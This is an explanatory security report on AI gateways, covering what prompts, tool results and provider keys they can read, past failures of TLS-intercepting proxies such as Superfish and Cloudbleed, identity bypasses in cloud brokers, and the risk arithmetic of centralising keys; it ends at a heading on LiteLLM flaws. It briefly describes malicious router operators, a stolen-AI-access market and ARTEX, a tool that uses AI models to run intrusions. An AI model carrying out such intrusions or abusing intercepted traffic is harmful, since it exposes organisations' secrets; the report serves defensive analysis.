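# AI gateways as attack targets and surveillance points

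## What an AI gateway does and what passes through it

An AI gateway is a service that sits between an organisation's applications and the AI models they use. It checks each request against the organisation's rules, forwards it to the model and keeps a record. Anthropic defines a gateway for its coding agent, Claude Code, as a proxy that an organisation runs between the agent and a model provider. A proxy is a server that passes traffic from one machine to another, and a model provider is a company that runs models and sells access to them.

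A gateway has to be able to read this traffic to apply rules to its content. This lets a company see and limit what its staff and software send to AI models, but anyone else who gains control of the gateway can see the same traffic. How much they can see depends on what the traffic contains and where its encryption ends.

### Prompts, tool calls and encryption

A prompt is whatever an application sends to a model, which can include a question, standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and attached documents. The model's answer, called the completion, may be prose or structured output for a program to act on. A tool call is structured output requesting that software take an action, such as running a command or querying a database. The model cannot take these actions itself, so the program built around it, called an agent, does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues,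 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent sends the model a list of available tools, executes the tool calls that come back, and includes the results in its next request. A coding agent's tools include the command line and the package installer on the developer's machine, so its tool calls run with the developer's authority.

Providers charge for use and identify each paying customer by a provider key, a secret string sent with each request. Anyone who has the key can use the service at the customer's expense.

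TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser, protects data travelling between two machines. Someone tapping the network between them sees scrambled data, while the machines at each end have it in plaintext, or readable form. When an application connects directly to a provider, only those two have the plaintext. A gateway splits the path into two encrypted connections, one from the application to the gateway and one from the gateway to the provider, so it can read the data too. Xie and colleagues point out that such a server is meant to work this way, and that it holds the whole exchange in plaintext for as long as each request lasts.

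### One request from start to finish

A developer connects a coding agent to a gateway with two settings, which in Anthropic's example are an address and a gateway key. Suppose the developer then types "fix the failing build".

Claude Code opens a TLS connection to the gateway and presents a credential that identifies the developer. Some gateways issue a long-lived key as the credential. The Claude apps gateway, which Anthropic ships with Claude Code, instead has developers sign in through their company's sign-in page and issues a token tied to a session that lasts one hour by default.

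The gateway, or a server just in front of it, then decrypts the request. In the production layouts that Anthropic documents, a server called a load balancer spreads requests over several copies of the gateway, which accept unencrypted web traffic. If TLS ends at the load balancer, that server can read the prompts too.

The gateway then checks the request against its rules. Some rules concern only the sender, namely whether this developer may use the requested model and whether the team has money left in its budget. Others require inspecting the request's content. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is an AI Gateway?* lists searches for personal data, breaches of company policy and prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. If the request passes, the gateway replaces the developer's credential with the organisation's provider key and sends the request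 over the second TLS connection to the provider specified in the gateway's configuration.

A gateway in front of a coding agent can read traffic far more easily than it can safely remove anything from it. Palo Alto Networks places a check of the output before the reply returns to the application. But the reply arrives in pieces as the model writes it, and Anthropic warns operators that Claude Code stalls if a gateway holds a reply until it is complete. Examining a whole answer before releasing any of it therefore makes Claude Code harder to use. Many gateways also offer to mask personal data in requests, but Anthropic advises operators to inspect requests without modifying them, because a rewritten request's headers may no longer match its body, and the provider may reject a conversation whose earlier messages have changed.

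The gateway writes its record and passes the completion to the agent. In this example, the completion will probably be a tool call to run the build. The agent runs it and sends the error output back through the gateway in a second request. If the error points to a configuration file, the model issues a tool call to read it. The agent then sends the file's contents through the gateway in a third request, including any database password in the file, even though nobody pasted that password into a prompt.

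| Stage | What is readable at the gateway |
|---|---|
| Sign-in | The developer's gateway credential and network address; with company sign-in, also an email address and group memberships |
| First request | Standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's question, and any document or secret pasted with it |
| Forwarding | The provider key, the model and the provider |
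| Completion | The model's text and its tool calls, with the commands, file paths and new code they contain |
| Later requests | The earlier messages again, plus tool results: file contents, command output, and any passwords or keys in them |
| Record | User, model, token counts, cost and response time; prompts and completions if the operator has chosen to keep them |

Claude Code resends earlier messages with later requests, so a single request captured late in a session can contain most of what came before it.

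Some of the agent's traffic bypasses the gateway. Claude Code fetches updates and plugin catalogues directly, and its check on whether a web address is safe to open goes straight to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic notes that a developer with a separate provider key can also call the provider directly unless the company blocks that path on its network. Anthropic's other remedy, available in recent versions of Claude Code, is a centrally managed setting that blocks any session pointed somewhere other than the company's gateway. Without such measures, the gateway records only the traffic of people who use it.

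### Who runs the intermediary, and whose data it handles

A company can run the gateway itself using software such as LiteLLM, a server that gives the company's applications one address for more than 100 model providers. Administrators issue each person or project a virtual key, a gateway credential with its own budget and list of permitted models. The traffic comes from the company's staff and software, though it may well contain customers' data. It stays on machines the company controls until it is sent to the provider.

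Gateways vary in how much they keep. LiteLLM introduced prompt storage in its spending logs as an option, off by default. Anthropic states that its gateway doesn't log or store the content of prompts and completions, although the company can choose to collect more detailed logs, which may include commands and file paths. A gateway that reads everything may keep little more than counts, so the fact that it reads conversations doesn't show that it stores them.

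Palo Alto Networks separates a gateway's data plane, which processes requests, from its control plane, which handles administration by setting routes, rules, users and keys. A vendor may host the control plane even when a company runs the data plane inside its own network. The administrative functions can also reach beyond model traffic. For example, the Claude apps gateway can push settings to developers' machines, including settings that run commands there.

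A hosted router is an AI gateway run by an outside company that forwards requests to many model providers. OpenRouter (2026) reported in May that it handled 25 trillion tokens a week, up from 5 trillion six months earlier, for more than eight million developers. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and the units in which providers bill. The operator of a hosted router handles the plaintext of many unrelated customers.

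By default, OpenRouter does not store prompts or completions. The exceptions are customers who opt in, suspected child sexual abuse material, and certain endpoints where OpenRouter or the provider may retain content to prevent abuse. OpenRouter still processes content it does not store. Its policy provides for screening requests to detect child sexual abuse material, and it samples a small number of prompts to sort them by subject. It also stores metadata, such as token counts and response times, for every request. The model provider then applies its own retention policy, which OpenRouter lists for each provider.

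Xie and colleagues analyze attacks by malicious router operators, which are a real concern for anyone who sends traffic through a stranger's server. A company that runs its own gateway has more reason to worry about intruders, careless configuration and its own administrators. Abuse by router operators is therefore weak evidence of how often company-run gateways have security problems, even though routers and these gateways occupy the same technical position.

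Security vendors' inspection services work differently, because users never send requests to them directly. When an employee opens ChatGPT in a browser, the company's network routes the connection through the vendor. To read the traffic, the vendor must use TLS interception, which means ending the encrypted connection partway, reading the traffic, and opening a second encrypted connection to ChatGPT. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) describes a service that captures both prompts and replies in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It sorts prompts into categories such as credentials, source code and customer data, and its log can link all the messages in a conversation. Cloudflare encrypts the stored logs with a key that the customer supplies, so that its own staff cannot read them, but it must first sort the prompts as plaintext, using models on its own network. Cloudflare's separate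 AI gateway product needs no interception, because applications send their requests directly to it.

The same vendors sell cloud access security brokers (CASBs), which monitor and control how employees use cloud services. Microsoft's *What is a cloud access security broker (CASB)?* defines one as a policy enforcement point between a company's users and its cloud providers. A CASB can sit in the path of the traffic, or it can connect to the company's account at a provider and examine what is already there. Cloudflare (2025) announced account connections for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The ChatGPT and Claude connections searched uploaded files for sensitive data, and Cloudflare planned to add prompt searches later. With either method, the vendor reads content that belongs to its client and the client's employees.

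Gateways for agents' tools sit between an agent and the tools it calls. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026) calls MCP the standard method for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Each tool has a small server that accepts the agent's calls, and the gateway sits in front of a group of these servers. The gateway that Aptible describes checks whether the caller may use the tool, forwards the call if so, and logs the attempt either way. The company using the agents may run the gateway itself. Docker's, for example, starts automatically on a developer's machine with one of Docker's desktop products. Docker also manages the tools' credentials and offers to scan calls in both directions for secrets. These credentials give access to databases and business systems,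 whereas a provider key gives access only to a model account.

A tool gateway cannot see the model calls that led to a tool call, but a model gateway sees the tool's result once the agent includes it in the next prompt. Where a company uses both, the same customer record passes through both. The protocol's July 2026 revision repeats the name of the requested method in the request's headers, so an intermediary can route a call without opening the body (agentgateway, 2026), though it still needs the body to search for secrets. There is little agreement on what else such an intermediary may do. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* is a draft by one of the company's own teams, and Gaikwad (2026) wrote in *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* in August that no specification yet defined how these intermediaries must behave.

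Products do not respect these boundaries very strictly. LiteLLM, for one, puts MCP tools behind the same virtual keys as its models.

### Fewer provider keys, one more reader

Organisations adopt gateways mostly for administrative reasons. Anthropic lists having one place to hold credentials, attribute usage, cap spending, log requests and change provider without touching developers' machines. Before the Claude apps gateway, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud* (2026), running Claude Code on those two clouds meant creating a cloud credential for each developer. A company with 200 developers and three providers could end up with 600 provider keys on laptops. With a gateway, it needs three provider keys on one server and 200 gateway credentials, which it can revoke individually as people leave. It must also secure the gateway and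 keep it up to date.

A gateway adds to the places where a prompt can be read. The prompt is still readable on the developer's machine and at the provider, and it also becomes readable at the gateway and in any log store attached to it. Better key handling does not change this. Xie and colleagues, among others, propose that the gateway read prompts only inside protected hardware, but an ordinary gateway works on plaintext that its operator can access.

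A company can add a gateway that reads its traffic without getting rid of any keys. LiteLLM's *Claude Code with Bring Your Own Key (BYOK)* describes a configuration in which the gateway forwards each user's own provider credential instead of substituting a central one. Similarly, if a developer with a saved subscription login sets only the gateway's address in Claude Code and no gateway credential, requests go through the gateway but are still billed to the developer's own subscription. In both cases, the company has as many separate credentials as before, and each one now also passes through the gateway.

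## Decrypting traffic in the middle: what web proxies and cloud access brokers showed

Long before AI gateways existed, companies read their staff's web traffic through a central web proxy between the office and the internet. They used it to block malware, keep people off certain sites and stop confidential files from leaving. As websites moved to HTTPS, which carries web traffic inside TLS, the proxies could no longer read the pages, so vendors added TLS interception. Researchers have tested these products since at least 2012, so their failures are much better documented than those of AI gateways, although some come from a mechanism that most AI gateways do not use.

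### How a proxy stands in for a website

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. The file is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a web address. The browser keeps a list of the authorities it trusts, known as the root store. It accepts the connection if the signature traces back to an authority on that list, the name matches and the certificate is in date. Otherwise it shows a warning. The server must also prove that it holds the private half of the key. An intruder in the middle fails these checks, because no authority should sign a certificate in the bank's name for anyone else.

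A company that wants to intercept traffic gets around the test by making its proxy a certificate authority. An administrator generates a root certificate for the proxy and installs it in the root store of every company device, while the matching private key stays on the proxy. When an employee opens the bank's site, the proxy creates a substitute certificate in the bank's name, signs it with its own key and sends it to the browser. The browser finds the proxy's root certificate in its store and shows no warning. The proxy also opens its own connection to the real bank and relays traffic between the bank and the browser.

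The browser never receives the bank's own certificate, so it cannot check it. Some sites also used a stricter check called key pinning, which tells browsers to accept only particular keys for that site. But as Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, Chrome, Firefox and Safari skip the pinning check when a certificate leads back to a root that an administrator has installed. An employee could still discover the proxy by reading the issuer's name in the certificate's details, but few people do.

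The proxy's certificate check is now the only one protecting the employee from an impostor. Suppose an attacker diverts the traffic between the proxy and the bank and presents a fake certificate in the bank's name. A browser would reject it, but if the proxy accepts it, the proxy issues the browser a valid substitute and the employee sees the usual padlock. A proxy can also hide weak encryption. Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, found four products that accepted website certificates with 512-bit keys, which are short enough for an attacker to break. The products then gave the browser a certificate with a 2,048-bit key, so the browser could not detect the weak one.

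Anyone who copies the proxy's private key can impersonate any website to any device that trusts the proxy's root certificate, even when the device is outside the office.

### How much traffic, and how much weaker

Durumeric and colleagues measured interception from the websites' side. A client opens a TLS connection by listing the encryption methods and features it supports, and each family of browsers has a recognisable list. The web request that follows names the browser. If the request names Firefox but the list is one that Firefox never sends, some other program has opened the connection. The researchers worked out which lists the four main browsers and popular interception products send, then checked 7.75 billion connection openings against them. These were collected in 2015 and 2016 at Mozilla's Firefox update servers, a group of shopping sites, and Cloudflare's network, which then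 carried about 5% of web traffic.

They also graded each intercepted connection and compared the grade with the one the named browser would have earned without interception. They gave the lowest grade to connections that an attacker on the network could have decrypted.

| Where measured | Connections intercepted | Of those, less secure | Of those, more secure | Of those, severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
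| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 0.0% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 4.1% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | 10.9% | 45.3% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

Two earlier studies had estimated that 0.2% and 0.4% of connections were intercepted. Durumeric and colleagues could not fully explain why their own estimate was higher, but one of those studies measured connections to Facebook, and the companies most likely to intercept traffic may also block Facebook.

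The Cloudflare rate is the least certain of the three. The raw figure was 31%, but bots posing as browsers inflated it, and the researchers reached 10.9% by counting only large American networks that mainly serve end users. The Firefox figures are limited as evidence about companies because almost half of the intercepted connections appeared to come from a software library on Android phones, mostly on mobile carriers' networks. The researchers could not tell which app was responsible.

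The best evidence on company proxies comes from the part of the shopping traffic in which extra headers revealed a network proxy. Interception weakened security on 62.3% of those connections, left it severely broken on 58.1%, and improved it on 0.9%. Durumeric and colleagues also examined by hand 25 networks with heavy traffic and very high interception rates, mainly at financial firms, government agencies and educational institutions. Interception had weakened security on 24 of them.

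A proxy can improve security when an employee's browser is outdated, because a proxy with current software makes a stronger connection to the website than the browser could. This accounts for much of the improvement at Cloudflare, because browsers had recently dropped RC4, an old cipher that older versions still offered. But proxies also become outdated, and that weakens connections for everyone behind them, including people who keep their browsers up to date.

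These percentages measure how common the weaknesses were, and nobody knows how many attackers exploited them. An attacker would have to get between the proxy and the website, which is much harder than sending a phishing email. But the figures show that many organisations bought security products that gave them weaker encryption than a browser would have provided on its own.

### Tests of the products themselves

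The same researchers tested twelve network proxies with their default settings. Eleven weakened connections, and five introduced severe flaws. The exception, from Blue Coat, copied the browser's list of encryption methods when it connected to the website. It received a good grade, but the grade covered only the opening of the connection. None of the products carried out the further checks that browsers had added, such as consulting the browser makers' lists of withdrawn certificates.

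Some antivirus programs and parental controls intercept traffic on the user's computer. De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan (2016), in *Killed by Proxy*, surveyed 55 such products for Windows and found 14 that installed a root certificate, 12 of which intercepted TLS connections. They fed those products deliberately faulty certificates, tried to extract their private keys, and compared the connection between browser and product with the one between product and website. All 14 weakened security in some way. Four let an attacker impersonate any website as soon as the user installed them, and two more did so once the user switched on filtering.

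One version of Kaspersky's antivirus kept intercepting traffic after its 30-day trial expired, but then accepted every certificate, valid or not. Because the licence had lapsed, it could not update itself to the version that fixed the problem. BullGuard's product checked the names in a chain of certificates but not the signatures. Uninstalling eight of the 14 products left their root certificates behind. In nine cases, a program without administrator rights could obtain the private key, sometimes because the product stored it unencrypted.

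De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan also looked for signs of abuse. They searched a scan of public web servers for certificates signed with any of the 14 products' roots and found one, on a Russian hosting site. That is mildly reassuring, but the scan would not have caught an attacker who used a stolen key on a café's Wi-Fi without putting a certificate on a public server.

Waked and colleagues studied the appliances that companies install on their networks, where one flaw can affect hundreds or thousands of people. Between July 2017 and March 2018 they tested 13 products with 32 kinds of faulty certificate, again with the default settings. Four products checked no certificates by default, and one of these, Comodo's, still checked none after the researchers switched checking on. Only three checked for revoked certificates. Trend Micro, McAfee and CacheGuard each shipped their product with the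 same private key in every installation, so an attacker could install a copy, extract the key and use it against any customer who had not replaced it. Trend Micro encrypted its key, but the researchers guessed the password, "trend", using a list of common English words.

Reporting the problems to vendors did not help much. The team contacted six companies after its first tests, and three replied, one with an automatic message. Netgate, which makes pfSense, said it opposed TLS interception on principle but included it because customers asked for it. Some products got worse between versions. A newer release of Cisco's appliance accepted 512-bit keys that the previous release had blocked, and WebTitan fixed one known weakness but began accepting an obsolete version of the protocol.

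These products are all at least eight years old, so the counts are a poor guide to what vendors sell today. But the cause of the problem remains. Browser makers work full time on certificate checking and release fixes within days. Proxy vendors have to keep up with them on a feature that few customers test, because users see no difference between a proxy that checks certificates properly and one that accepts them all.

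### Superfish and Cloudbleed

Superfish is the best-known case of one private key shared by many machines. In 2014 Lenovo began selling laptops with VisualDiscovery, an advertising program made by the company Superfish. When a user pointed at a product on a web page, the program showed pop-up adverts for similar goods. To do that on encrypted pages, it installed its own root certificate and intercepted the browser's connections. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2017) estimated that hundreds of thousands of laptops were affected.

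Those laptops all trusted the same root certificate and contained its private key, protected by the same password. In February 2015 the security researcher Robert Graham described on his blog, Errata Security, how he had extracted the certificate and cracked the password, which was "komodia", the name of the company that supplied the interception component. With the key, Graham could impersonate a Lenovo owner's bank when they were both on the same public Wi-Fi network. The program also failed to check websites' certificates properly, so an attacker might not have needed the key.

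The US cybersecurity agency's alert, *Lenovo Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing*, warned that uninstalling the program in the ordinary way left its root certificate behind, so the laptop remained open to the same attack. Komodia had also sold its component to other companies, and Durumeric and colleagues later identified eight pieces of unwanted software built on it. Dell made a similar mistake. In November 2015, two of its laptop models were found to contain a shared root certificate along with its private key.

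In 2017, Lenovo settled charges brought by the FTC and 32 state attorneys general. The settlement required it to get customers' consent before preinstalling such software and to run a security programme with outside audits for 20 years. According to the FTC, the program had sent Superfish only limited data, such as the addresses of the sites people visited, although it could have collected passwords and medical information too. Most of the danger came from outsiders who could use Superfish's key.

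The Cloudbleed incident of 2017 happened without a stolen key or a failure of TLS. Cloudflare runs a reverse proxy, which sits in front of websites at their owners' request. Visitors' encrypted connections end on Cloudflare's servers, which handle traffic for a great many sites and can alter pages in transit, for example by changing insecure links to secure ones.

The program that read the pages for this purpose contained a bug. TLSeminar's *Cloudflare Leak*, from a university course on TLS, explains that the bug had leaked nothing for several years because of how the web server arranged its memory. Cloudflare then began to replace the program with a newer one. Running the new program slightly changed the memory arrangement, and the old bug began to leak data. On certain pages, the server read past the end of the page and added whatever came next in its memory, often another customer's traffic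 in plaintext. Visitors received these fragments without requesting them, and search engines stored copies.

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, noticed the stray data in February 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that during the worst days, from 13 to 18 February, the bug may have leaked data in about one in 3.3 million requests. The share was tiny, but the number of requests was enormous, and Cloudflare's chief technology officer said that data had leaked across 3,438 web domains. Cloudflare corrected the error within hours of learning of it. In *Quantifying the Impact of "Cloudbleed"* (2017), the company called the bug extremely serious and its potential impact massive. Ormandy praised the company's first account of the bug but thought it "severely downplays the risk to customers", because other crawlers had probably collected leaked data inadvertently.

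A website's owner could not prevent this. Even if the faulty feature was active only on another site, the owner's data could leak because it passed through the same servers.

### The official advice

After Durumeric and colleagues published their study, US-CERT (2017), the US government's computer emergency team, told organisations to weigh the pros and cons of inspection products before installing them. The National Security Agency (NSA) went further in November 2019 with an advisory, *Managing Risk from Transport Layer Security Inspection*, which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2019), passed on to administrators.

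The NSA treated the inspection device as a target, since an intruder who controls it can read traffic from the whole organisation without breaking into each place where the data is kept. The agency also warned that the organisation's own administrators could use the device to collect passwords, and that an intruder could use the device's ability to issue certificates to make malicious software or websites look trustworthy. It did not, however, tell organisations to stop inspecting traffic.

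The NSA's main recommendation was to decrypt traffic only once. Some networks pass a connection through several inspection products in a row, each of which decrypts and re-encrypts it. Every extra product adds a place to attack and a set of certificate checks that may fail. The NSA also advised organisations to choose independently validated products, give the inspection device its own certificate authority, used for nothing else, confine decrypted traffic to an isolated part of the network, and monitor administrators' activity.

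### From web proxies to cloud access brokers

By the time of the NSA's advice, many companies kept their documents in services such as Microsoft 365, Salesforce and Dropbox rather than on their own networks. Employees could reach them from home or from a phone without going through the office proxy. In 2012 the research firm Gartner began using the term "cloud access security broker" (CASB) for products meant to deal with this. Start-ups such as Netskope, Skyhigh and Adallom sold the early ones, and larger companies soon entered the market through acquisitions, such as Microsoft's purchase of Adallom in 2015. Vendors now usually sell CASBs in a bundle with web proxies and remote access to company systems.

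Many early CASBs started by reading firewall logs to find out which cloud services employees were using. Vendors then developed three ways to access the content in order to control that use.

| Form | How it gets access | What it can read | What it typically keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward proxy | Software or network settings on company devices send web traffic to the broker, which uses TLS interception | Inspected traffic to any cloud service, including ones the company never approved | Logs of users, services and actions, and often extracts of content that broke a rule |
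| Reverse proxy | The company's sign-in page sends users to an approved service by way of the broker | Sessions with that service, on company or personal devices | Session logs, and often the same kind of extracts |
| Account connection | An administrator gives the broker access to the company's account at the cloud service | Files, messages and sharing settings already in the account | A lasting credential for the account, and an inventory of files and problems found |

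A forward proxy can inspect traffic to the widest range of services, but only from devices on which the company can install a root certificate. It has all the problems of older web proxies. Brokers usually exempt some destinations from decryption, such as banks or apps that reject substitute certificates, so they cannot read the content of that traffic.

A reverse proxy doesn't need a root certificate on the user's device, so it suits contractors who use their own laptops. After the user signs in, the browser connects to an address that belongs to the broker, which has an ordinary certificate for it, and the broker fetches pages from the cloud service. The broker must rewrite links in those pages to keep the user on its address, and a change to the service can stop this from working. The broker also can't inspect traffic to services that don't use the company's sign-in.

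With an account connection, the broker retrieves stored content through the cloud service's programming interface instead of inspecting live traffic, as with Cloudflare's connections to ChatGPT and Claude. It can find a confidential file that an employee shared from a home computer two years ago, which neither of the proxies could do. But it acts after the event, so someone may open a public link in the minutes before the broker withdraws it. The broker also holds a credential that works whether or not any employee is online, so a thief who steals it does not have to wait for traffic.

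Moving inspection into a vendor's cloud made sign-in much more important. An office appliance could treat all traffic from the office network as the company's, but a cloud service must identify the customer and user behind each connection. In August 2025, at the DEF CON conference, David Cash and Richard Warren of the security firm AmberWolf presented ways to bypass these identity checks in products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point.

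Zscaler's service did not properly verify the signature on the message that a company's sign-in system sends to confirm a user's identity. An attacker could forge this message and log in as an employee, with access to the web proxy and potentially to the company's internal systems. One of Netskope's methods of enrolling devices let an attacker enrol as a member of staff if they had the customer organisation's identifying key, which was the same for all its users. The researchers also found a fixed login key in Check Point's Perimeter 81 software. The key gave access to a file server that held logs from many customers, and the logs contained tokens that could be used to sign in.

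Zscaler fixed the fault on its own servers and published a vulnerability notice. Netskope had already issued an advisory on the enrolment weakness in 2024 and recommended a safer setting, but customers had to make the change themselves, and AmberWolf found that many still had not done so more than a year later. A vendor that runs a service centrally can fix a fault for all its customers within hours if the fix doesn't depend on their settings, but they are all exposed until it does.

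### Which lessons apply to AI gateways

Applications contact most AI gateways at the gateway's own address, and the gateway presents a certificate in its own name rather than another website's. Nobody has to install a root certificate that can be used to authenticate any site on the web. In this respect, an AI gateway resembles the reverse-proxy form of CASB. A thief who copies the private key for the gateway's certificate can impersonate that gateway, but not the developer's bank. AI gateways therefore have no close equivalent of Superfish, and the interception rates that Durumeric and colleagues measured are not evidence of how often gateways are insecure.

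Services that inspect ChatGPT sessions in employees' browsers rely on TLS interception, so all the findings from the studies of web proxies apply to them. Some companies also use an internal certificate authority to issue their gateway's certificate, so their devices trust a company root. These companies should keep the authority's private key isolated from the gateway, so that an intruder there cannot issue certificates for other sites.

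The outgoing connection carries the same risk in both designs. A coding agent can check that it has reached the gateway, but not that the gateway has reached the model provider. If the gateway accepts a false certificate, an attacker between the gateway and the provider can collect the prompts and the provider key, and forge the replies. Checking certificates is easier for an AI gateway than for a web proxy. A web proxy must handle every badly configured site that employees visit, which tempts administrators to relax its checks, whereas a gateway may connect to only a few providers, all with properly configured certificates.

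If the company's own web proxy intercepts TLS on the gateway's outgoing traffic, the gateway receives a substitute certificate from an authority that is not on its trusted list, and the connection fails. The correct remedy is to exempt the provider's address from interception or add the proxy's root certificate to the list. Programmers may be tempted instead to switch off certificate checking, which many software libraries allow with one setting. This removes the error message but also the protection. Even with the root certificate in place, the proxy and the gateway both decrypt each prompt, which is the arrangement the NSA advised against.

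Hosted routers are the closest parallel to Cloudbleed, because the prompts of unrelated customers pass through the same servers. Even if the operator keeps its promise not to store prompts, they can still leak from working memory, as the data did at Cloudflare. A company that runs its own gateway doesn't share it with other companies, but the gateway can still expose one employee's data to another, for instance if a cache of earlier replies gives an engineer an answer written for the personnel department.

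An intermediary must also keep up with changes in the systems on either side of it. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* describes how, in February 2017, a school web filter that could not handle TLS 1.3, then the new version of the protocol, took pupils' Chromebooks offline. Model providers change their interfaces far more often than TLS changes, so a neglected gateway is likely to break sooner than a neglected web proxy. Some failures are harder to notice than an outage. WebTitan's appliance failed to check certificates properly in tests in 2016, 2017 and 2018, while its customers browsed as usual.

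## One store of keys: why attackers seek out gateways and how they have got in

A gateway lets a company replace hundreds of provider keys on laptops with a few keys on one server. Thieves then have fewer places to look for keys, but the server is a far more valuable target than any one laptop. Whether this makes the company safer depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how attackers choose their targets.

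### Twenty small stores or one large one

Suppose a company has 20 equally valuable stores of keys, one for each team. Attackers have a 5% chance of breaching each store in a given year, and a breach of one store doesn't make a breach of another more likely. The company then loses one store a year on average, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. Now suppose it moves all the keys to a gateway that attackers also have a 5% chance of breaching each year. The average loss is the same, but the company now loses either all its keys or none in a given year, whereas with separate stores it would almost never lose them all in the same year.

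| | 20 separate stores | One gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss in a year | 1 store | 1 store's worth |
| Chance of losing anything | 64% | 5% |
| Chance of losing five stores or more | 0.3% | 5% |
| Chance of losing all 20 | Almost zero | 5% |

The 64% is 1 − 0.95²⁰, because the company avoids a loss only if none of its 20 stores is breached that year. With separate stores, it has a breach in about two years out of three, but the breach is nearly always small. With the gateway, most years pass without any loss, though the chance of losing everything at least once in ten years is about 40%. A company might reasonably prefer the gateway if even a small breach means hiring investigators and informing customers. A company that could not survive losing all its keys at once is better off with separate stores.

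Losing 20 stores together may also do more than 20 times as much damage as losing one. If one team's keys leak, the company can revoke them while the other teams keep working. Revoking every team's keys stops all the company's AI applications, and staff have to issue new ones while still working out what the intruder did. The intruder may also have read prompts from every team. On the other hand, the company has one incident to investigate instead of 20, and if several teams' keys draw on the same provider account, a single spending cap limits how much a thief can spend with all of them.

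A simple way to allow for this is to count the loss of one store as 1 and the loss of n stores taken together as nᵃ. If a is 1, losses simply add up. If a is greater than 1, losing everything together is worse than losing the same stores one at a time. Separate stores, each with a yearly breach chance of p, cost the company n × p a year on average. A gateway with a breach chance of q costs q × nᵃ. The gateway is the better choice on average when q × nᵃ is less than n × p, which rearranges to:

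q < p × n¹⁻ᵃ

For 20 stores with a 5% breach chance each, this gives the following limits.

| Value of a | Loss if all 20 stores go together | The gateway's yearly breach chance must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 | 9.1% |
| 1.0 | 20 | 5.0% |
| 1.3 | 49 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 89 | 1.1% |

At a = 1.3, the gateway must be about two and a half times less likely to be breached in a given year than one of the small stores for the company to break even. The limit falls as a company grows, reaching about 1.3% with 100 stores and the same a. These values of a are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own from what an outage and a full disclosure of its prompts would cost.

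A well-run gateway could plausibly stay under 2%. One team can patch a single server in an afternoon, keep it off the public internet and watch its logs. Hardly anyone takes that much care with the settings files on 20 teams' laptops. But a thief can still steal a gateway credential from one of those laptops and use up that developer's budget until somebody revokes the credential, and flaws in the gateway can make it much more powerful.

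The separate stores are also less independent than the example assumes. Teams copy one another's settings and install the same software, so one malicious package could steal the keys from all 20 stores in a day. The company already faces some risk of losing every key at once, so moving to a gateway adds less risk than the first table suggests.

### What attackers stand to gain

The chance of a breach has so far been treated as the same however much the gateway holds. But attackers choose where to spend their effort. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite poor security. They answered that someone who attacks a great many people has to profit across all the attempts. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account,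 but finding out a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts would yield. A year earlier, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley had argued that attackers who put effort into each victim need victims worth far more than average, and must be able to recognise them.

As an invented example, suppose a determined attempt to break in costs the attacker $500 and works one time in 20. If a team's key store is worth $1,000 to the attacker, an attempt brings in $50 on average, so it loses money. A gateway holding 20 such stores is worth $20,000, and an attempt on it brings in $1,000 on average. Merging the stores has made an attack worthwhile, even though the gateway is no easier to break into than each store was. In the earlier formula, q therefore tends to rise with n, and the company has to improve its security just to keep q from rising. It can also make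 the gateway worth less to an attacker, for example by setting a spending cap at each provider.

A thief can use a stolen key or sell it, since a market for stolen AI access exists. Techzine reported on a campaign that the security company Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Three connected groups found exposed AI servers, checked that the access worked and made money from it. Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

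Attacks are also becoming cheaper. ARTEX, an open-source program first released in July 2026, uses AI models to plan and carry out intrusions. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that it lets people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once, and that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. If an attempt costs $5 instead of $500, the $1,000 store in the example is worth attacking too. Cheaper attacks put both arrangements at more risk, but they weaken the case for keeping keys scattered because small stores are no longer protected by being worth too little to attack.

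A single flaw can also expose the keys of many companies if they run the same gateway software. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Daniel Geer and six other security specialists argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, in which one flaw could bring down a large share of the world's computers at once. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular gateway can likewise use it against every company that has not yet installed the fix. In Florêncio and Herley's terms, the attacker can spread the cost of finding the flaw over more victims.

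This argument is weaker as advice to a single company. Popular software attracts attackers, but it also attracts researchers who report flaws. An obscure product may have flaws that nobody has looked for, and it is still easy to break into if it has a default password. A company that runs several gateways for variety has to patch all of them. Variety across the economy makes it less likely that thousands of gateways are breached in the same week, which matters a great deal to model providers and insurers, but it doesn't much change the average loss at any one company.

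### LiteLLM's flaws in 2026

LiteLLM, the most popular open-source gateway, had a series of serious flaws in 2026, separate from the poisoned packages that attackers published under its name in March. Some of the flaws were found because LiteLLM's popularity led more people to look for them, so the number of known flaws is a poor basis for comparing it with products that few researchers have examined. The labels below that begin with CVE identify entries in the public catalogue of software flaws.

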